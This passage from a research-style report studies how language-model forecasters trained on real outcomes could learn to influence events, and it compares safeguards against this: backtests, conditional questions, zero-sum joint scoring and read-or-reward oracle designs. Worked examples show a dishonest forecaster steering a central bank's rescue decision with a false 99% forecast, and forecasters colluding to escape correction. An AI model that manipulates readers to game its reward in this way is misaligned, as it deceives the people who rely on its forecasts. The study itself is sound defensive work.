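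This shows that a model can learn a general habit of matching its confidence to its accuracy. But a model can also become better calibrated just by being more cautious, without understanding anything new. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a model that stays wrong but learns to hedge. A user who asks whether a government will fall wants a more informative answer than 50%, even if 50% is well calibrated. The training set also included many politics questions, so the experiment tests whether forecasting practice helps with exams, not whether practice on sport helps with politics.

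Han and colleagues found that after eight days of training in FutureWorld, their models did better than the original ones in most domains. They conclude that the training improved a general ability to gather information and reason. But FutureWorld balances its questions across domains, so the models were trained on nearly every domain they were tested on. The gains in politics, for example, could have come entirely from training on political questions. A fair test of general ability would leave one domain out of the training and keep it in the test.

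*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used that design in a different field, with models that predict how software will respond to an action, such as typing a command. One model trained only on a command-line terminal, and its score there rose by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose on three kinds of software it had not trained on: by 11.5 points for programming tasks, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to outside tools. On average, about two-thirds of the gain carried over. This is encouraging, but a parliament doesn't follow fixed rules as software does. The improvements also appeared within the first ten training steps, which may mean that the model quickly learned how to approach the task in general.

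Evidence is mixed on whether training on one question format improves forecasts in another. Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold and another on 20,000 open-ended questions from Forbes articles, then tested both on open-ended questions. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the original model scored −0.009, the model trained on yes-or-no questions scored 0.004, and the model trained on open-ended questions scored 0.086. Open-ended training also failed to help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The two training sets differed in topic as well as format, so either could explain the poor transfer, and either would be a problem for a developer who has to train on a narrow set of questions. By contrast, Han and colleagues trained models only on yes-or-no questions, and the models improved on a benchmark that also had multiple-choice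 and numeric questions. One possible reason is that these models also learned how to search the web, which helps with any format.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) finds that models' forecasting ability varies sharply with a question's domain and framing. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model scored better on politics than on economics, with more than 80 questions on each. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* found that letting models search for information improved the score in 60 of 72 combinations of model and domain. But every model got worse in at least one domain, so search can help on technology questions and hurt on questions about international conflict. Kimi K3, for example, lost 4.8 points on geopolitics.

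These differences suggest that forecasting isn't a single skill, but they don't settle whether training on one topic improves forecasts on others. Politics questions may be easier than economics questions, and a model with uneven scores can still be improving at the same rate on every topic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* compares forecasting benchmarks with ImageNet, a collection of pictures used to train image-recognition systems. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, but systems trained on it also learned to recognize other things. The paper says there is little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks generalizes in this way.

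The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because it uses backtests and needs no published forecasts. A developer could train one model on questions about all topics and a second on the same number of questions with politics and economics left out, then test both on political and economic questions. When Bosse and colleagues compared two forecasting methods on 500 questions, the average Brier scores were 0.132 and 0.141, and the better method won in 94.4% of random resamplings. Given that variation, a test would need roughly 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 302 questions in Chandak and colleagues' final test set would be too few.

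The result would still leave the gap that Hubinger and colleagues described, because good scores on past elections wouldn't show how a model behaves when voters read its forecasts.

### Quotas by topic

A developer who wants to preserve the mix could set a quota for each topic. FutureWorld already splits its 500 daily places evenly among domains where it can, but no domain can get more places than it has questions.

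Suppose a quota divides a batch of 500 questions equally among ten domains, each with about 200 questions available, so each gets 50 places. An influence screen then removes every economics question and all but 12 politics questions. The quota can only distribute the questions that remain, so economics gets no places and politics gets 12. The other eight domains share the remaining 488 places, or 61 each. The batch still has 500 questions, so a developer who looked only at its size would not notice the change.

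Giving the 12 political questions extra weight doesn't solve this. To fill 50 places, the model would see each one about four times and learn a lot about 12 particular events. The questions that pass the screen would also be unrepresentative. In the set from Bosse and colleagues, a screen might pass a question about whether eight F-16 fighters will arrive in Bulgaria by the end of the year, which is largely a matter of logistics. It might flag one about whether New Zealand will recognize a Palestinian state, which a few ministers decide. Filling the quota with questions like the first would restore the number labeled "international affairs" without teaching the model much about political choices.

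More than half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions are about security and defense, but 3,220 of those 3,353 come from one database of armed conflicts and use a few templates to ask whether violence will increase in a given place. These questions would fill any quota for security, but they would give the model practice at extrapolating counts. A quota would have to cover the type of question as well as the topic, for instance by reserving places for questions about government decisions, votes by large groups and measured totals.

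Generating more questions is a better remedy if the screen passes at least a few. If it passes 5% of political questions, the developer needs 20 candidates for each one that survives. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 to create their training set of 52,183 questions, or roughly four cents each. At 20 times that price, 10,000 political questions would cost about $8,400, which is small compared with the cost of training. The supply of events is a bigger obstacle than money, since there are only so many elections and treaties in a month, and more questions about the same election add little. Generating more questions also doesn't make the survivors more typical.

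The developer could instead apply the quota before the threshold and keep the 50 political questions with the lowest estimated influence, even if some are above the usual limit. Accepting weak influence to keep politics in the mix seems reasonable because a forecaster gains so little from it, as long as an upper limit still excludes strong influence. For a topic like bank runs, nearly every question might be above that upper limit, and the topic would stay empty unless the developer could keep the flagged questions in another form, such as by rewriting them.

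## Alternatives to discarding a flagged question

If a screen flags "Will the bank fail by June?" because a published forecast could start a run, the developer doesn't have to delete the question. The developer could instead train the model on it later, reword it, or change the reward so that the model gains nothing by influencing the outcome. Of these options, only training on the question later is already routine for language models.

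### Waiting until the bank has failed or survived

Once the answer is known in July, the developer can use the question in a backtest. The developer has to draw new rollouts then, with the later news hidden from the model, because rewarding a forecast that people read in May would still reward any influence it had on the outcome.

Backtests can cover topics where a screen removes many questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training a model on resolved questions, using only information available on the forecast date. Its examples include whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff in February 2026 and whether the Trump administration would end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. A strict screen for live training would probably flag both.

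The main drawback is delay, since a question with a two-year deadline contributes nothing for two years. *AlphaBet* gets more training data from each event by using forecasts from several dates before it resolved. In the bank example, the model could forecast as of January, March and May. These three forecasts are less useful than three separate questions because they share one outcome.

Leakage is another drawback. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data. A question that resolved last month is fairly safe, but the developer can't reuse it with a newer model trained on text about the bank's failure.

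Hubinger and colleagues consider a stricter policy to reduce the risk that a model imitates hostile AI systems. Developers would train only on old data and never ask the model about the future, which could make their models much less competitive. Holding back some flagged questions limits a model far less, because it can still answer other questions about the future.

### Rewriting it as a conditional question

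The developer could instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if the central bank rescues it, and how likely it is to fail without a rescue. This removes the forecast's influence through the central bank's decision, though not its influence on depositors.

Suppose the true chance of failure is 50% with a rescue and 95% without one, and the central bank chooses whichever option has the lower forecast.

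| Forecaster | Forecast with rescue | Forecast without rescue | Central bank's decision | True chance of failure | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 95% | Rescue | 50% | 0.25 |
| Dishonest | 99% | 95% | No rescue | 95% | 0.0475 |

The dishonest forecaster gains by steering the decision, as in the earlier example of the two plans. Nobody checks the 99% forecast, because the developer can score only forecasts about the branch that occurs.

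Even an honest forecaster learns little about outcomes under a condition that rarely occurs. For example, a forecaster might make two forecasts for each troubled bank, one assuming that a central bank rescues it and one assuming that none does. If central banks rescue one in ten of these banks, 1,000 pairs of forecasts produce only about 100 scores for the rescue forecasts.

Boeken and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that removes the incentive to steer the decision by leaving it partly to chance. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank with a probability of 90%. The developer divides the score by the probability of the decision made, which is 0.9 for a rescue and 0.1 otherwise. On average both decisions then count equally, whatever the odds, so a forecaster gains nothing by changing the odds. But no responsible central bank would abandon one bank in ten at random, as this scheme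 requires. The developer would also have to know the odds or have an unbiased estimate of them, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an estimate exists.

The two conditional forecasts also don't answer the user's original question, the overall chance of failure. If failure has a 50% chance with a rescue and a 95% chance without one, and the chance of a rescue is 80%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%. But the 80% is a forecast of the central bank's decision, so if the model supplies it, the forecast can again influence the outcome.

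Language models can at least answer conditional questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked them for probabilities about a stock's return given that the stock remained listed, though as a test and not as training. Bosse and colleagues call conditional questions perhaps the most promising extension of their question generator, because such questions would help people compare policies.

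### Scoring two forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) offers a way to reward conditional forecasts without randomizing decisions. A forecaster scored alone could, for example, persuade a hospital to withhold extra care by falsely claiming that the care raises the risk of death.

Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters the same question and rewarding each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the bank's failure is easier to predict without a rescue, every forecaster's score improves equally in that case, and the subtraction cancels the improvement.

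The central bank also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it goes by the most favorable forecast for each option. With two forecasters and the same bank, there are three cases to consider:

- **Both are honest.** The central bank rescues the bank, and each forecaster's reward is zero.
- **One says 99% for the rescue and the other says 50%.** The central bank goes by the 50% and rescues the bank. The dishonest forecaster's Brier score is 0.49 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the dishonest one loses 0.24.
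- **Both say 99%.** There is no rescue and each reward is zero, but either forecaster could gain 0.24 by switching to the truth.

Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing its answer, the decision maker chooses the option it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are accurate. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Other rewards are therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

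Some developers may already compute nearly the same reward as Hudson's. If the training program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, the result is Hudson's reward times a constant, three-quarters for a group of four. However, the decision maker would have to see all four answers, because otherwise a false forecast for the branch not taken would not lower the reward. Many programs also divide by the spread of scores within the group. *AlphaBet* shows that this can change which forecast scores best on questions with more than two outcomes, so a developer who wants Hudson's guarantee should leave that step out.

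The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose one knows them, while the other believes that the chance of failure is 70% with a rescue and 65% without one. If the first forecaster is honest, the central bank rescues the bank, and the first forecaster gains 0.04 over its rival. If it instead reports a 99% chance of failure with a rescue, the central bank follows the rival's forecast and doesn't rescue the bank. The rival's forecast is less accurate for that case, so the better-informed forecaster gains 0.09 and again has an incentive to steer the decision.

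The proof also assumes that each forecaster pursues its own reward and doesn't collude. Two forecasters that agreed to say 99% would each get zero, the same as if both had been honest, although each could always gain by breaking the agreement. Two copies of one model could also make the same false forecast without any agreement. If every rollout gives the same answer, all the rewards are zero and training doesn't correct the error.

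Cooperation among forecasters can also help. When a decision is based on the average of three or more forecasters, all of them might understate the value of the best option so badly that no single one could correct the average. Hudson notes that a group working together could correct it.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Without the zero-sum reward, the networks learned to steer decisions toward predictable outcomes. Their forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum reward, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

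In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. The zero-sum reward worked best when the two forecasts came from one network with different parts randomly switched off (dropout). It reduced the steering faster and further than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision, which Hudson compares to training on historical data. Backtesting may therefore be a slow way to correct a model that has already learned to influence events, though the only evidence for this comes from a toy environment.

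In a project report on the funding site Manifund, Hudson says that dropout removes the need to train a second model and gives both forecasters the same information. Giving the forecasters different information had no effect in the toy environment, but Hudson doubts that a general solution exists without unrealistic assumptions. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a language model. It also requires a decision maker who follows a known rule, which a central bank might do but a crowd of depositors wouldn't.

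### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that works even when nobody knows how readers will react. For each question, chance determines one of two things:

1. People read the answer, and the system gets no reward for it.
2. The answer stays hidden until the event resolves, and an automatic program then rewards the system for its accuracy.

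As Everitt and colleagues point out, the system never has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world. Its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, a company made its ordinary profit. If investors and customers saw it, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would ordinarily make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's errors on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. An accurate published forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

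Users therefore get the answer to a slightly different question. That may be what they want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks should ideally lead people to prevent what was forecast, and a forecast that an epidemic will occur if nobody is warned gives governments a good reason to act. This kind of forecast is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn.

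The design greatly reduces the number of rewarded answers. FutureWorld, the system from Han and colleagues, yields about 320 usable questions a day. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 rewarded questions and either applies the design to every question or only to the 26% flagged by the earlier example screen, which caught 80% of influenceable questions:

| Share of answers hidden | Rewarded per day, all questions | Days to reach 10,000 | Rewarded per day, flagged questions only | Days to reach 10,000 |
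|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 63 | 279 | 36 |
| 10% | 32 | 313 | 245 | 41 |
| 1% | 3 | 3,125 | 238 | 42 |

If the developer hides 1% of all answers, training takes more than eight years. With the screen, it takes six weeks, but fewer than one flagged question a day would be rewarded. Hiding half the flagged answers would raise that to about 42 a day, but users would miss half of the forecasts they probably care about most. A developer who ran the earlier experiment, which publishes a random half of the forecasts, could train on the withheld half without hiding any more answers.

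Hiding an answer is also difficult. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the second system's answer could influence the event. A chatbot's developer would have to hide the forecast from every user until June, including those who ask whether the bank will survive.

The event also has to play out the same way when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The system learns nothing useful unless doctors try the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast.

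*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real users would see every answer. This requires, however, a system that plans with an explicit model of the world, which ordinary outcome-based training of a language model doesn't provide.

### Giving the question less weight

Finally, the developer can keep the question but give it less weight in training. One simple rule multiplies the question's weight by 1 − 2*b*, where *b* is its estimated influence, and by zero if *b* is 0.5 or more. In the earlier examples, the interest-rate question with *b* = 0.075 would keep 85% of its weight and the layoffs question with *b* = 0.2 would keep 60%. An error of 0.09 in *b* would change the weight by 0.18, whereas with a fixed cutoff the same error could determine whether the question is kept.

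Giving a flagged question less weight doesn't change which forecast scores best on it. In the earlier case of strong influence, an extreme forecast gains 0.05 over the honest forecast of 50%, and at a tenth of the weight it still gains 0.005. If a model can recognize influenceable questions, down-weighting may only make it learn more slowly to give extreme forecasts on them.

Down-weighting flagged questions works better if the model can't tell them apart from harmless ones. On a harmless question with a true chance of 50%, an extreme forecast loses 0.25, which cancels the gain from five questions whose outcomes the forecast could strongly influence. If those questions get a tenth of the weight, the same loss cancels the gain from 50 of them.

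If the training program divides rewards by their spread within each group, giving a flagged question a weight of 0.1 by multiplying all its rewards by that number has no effect, because the spread shrinks by the same factor. The developer has to apply the weight after the division.

### When a screen is still needed

| Option | What it protects against | Main cost | Tried on a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
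| Backtest after resolution | Rewards for influence during training | Delay and leaked answers | Yes, routinely |
| Conditional question | Influence through the decision named in the condition | Only one branch is scored, so the forecaster may steer the decision | In tests, but apparently not in training |
| Two competing forecasters | Steering a decision between known options | Needs equal information, no collusion and a decision maker who follows the rule | Apparently not; small networks only |
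| Read or reward | Influence through readers of the rewarded answer | Few rewarded answers, and forecasts for a world in which nobody read them | Apparently not; one small network |
| Down-weighting | Part of the incentive to influence events | Needs an estimate of *b* | Apparently not |

A developer doesn't need an influence screen if they train only on backtests or apply the read-or-reward design to every question. The other options require knowing something about each question. Down-weighting needs an estimate of *b*, so it is a screen with a gradual cutoff. Writing a conditional question requires more knowledge, because the developer has to identify every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

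A screen is most useful to a developer who wants to both publish forecasts and reward them, because the developer can then reserve the slower or more expensive treatment for flagged questions. Backtests seem the best default for those questions, since developers already know how to run them and they don't depend on how readers behave.

The screen can also be stricter if the developer saves flagged questions for a backtest instead of deleting them. The earlier example screen wrongly flagged 9,393 of 46,965 harmless questions. Saving these questions only delays their use, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would if they were deleted. A miss is as harmful as before, so the developer can reasonably flag anything doubtful. Most political questions would still reach the training set, a few months later.

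A developer can be more lenient with some open-ended questions, where the model names one answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question suitable if publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. In the earlier example of the agency head, if the favorite had a 60% chance instead of 25%, naming the favorite would earn 0.96 on average, while naming the rival would still earn 0.39. The forecast could influence the appointment, but the model would not gain by naming the rival, so the developer could leave the question in live training.
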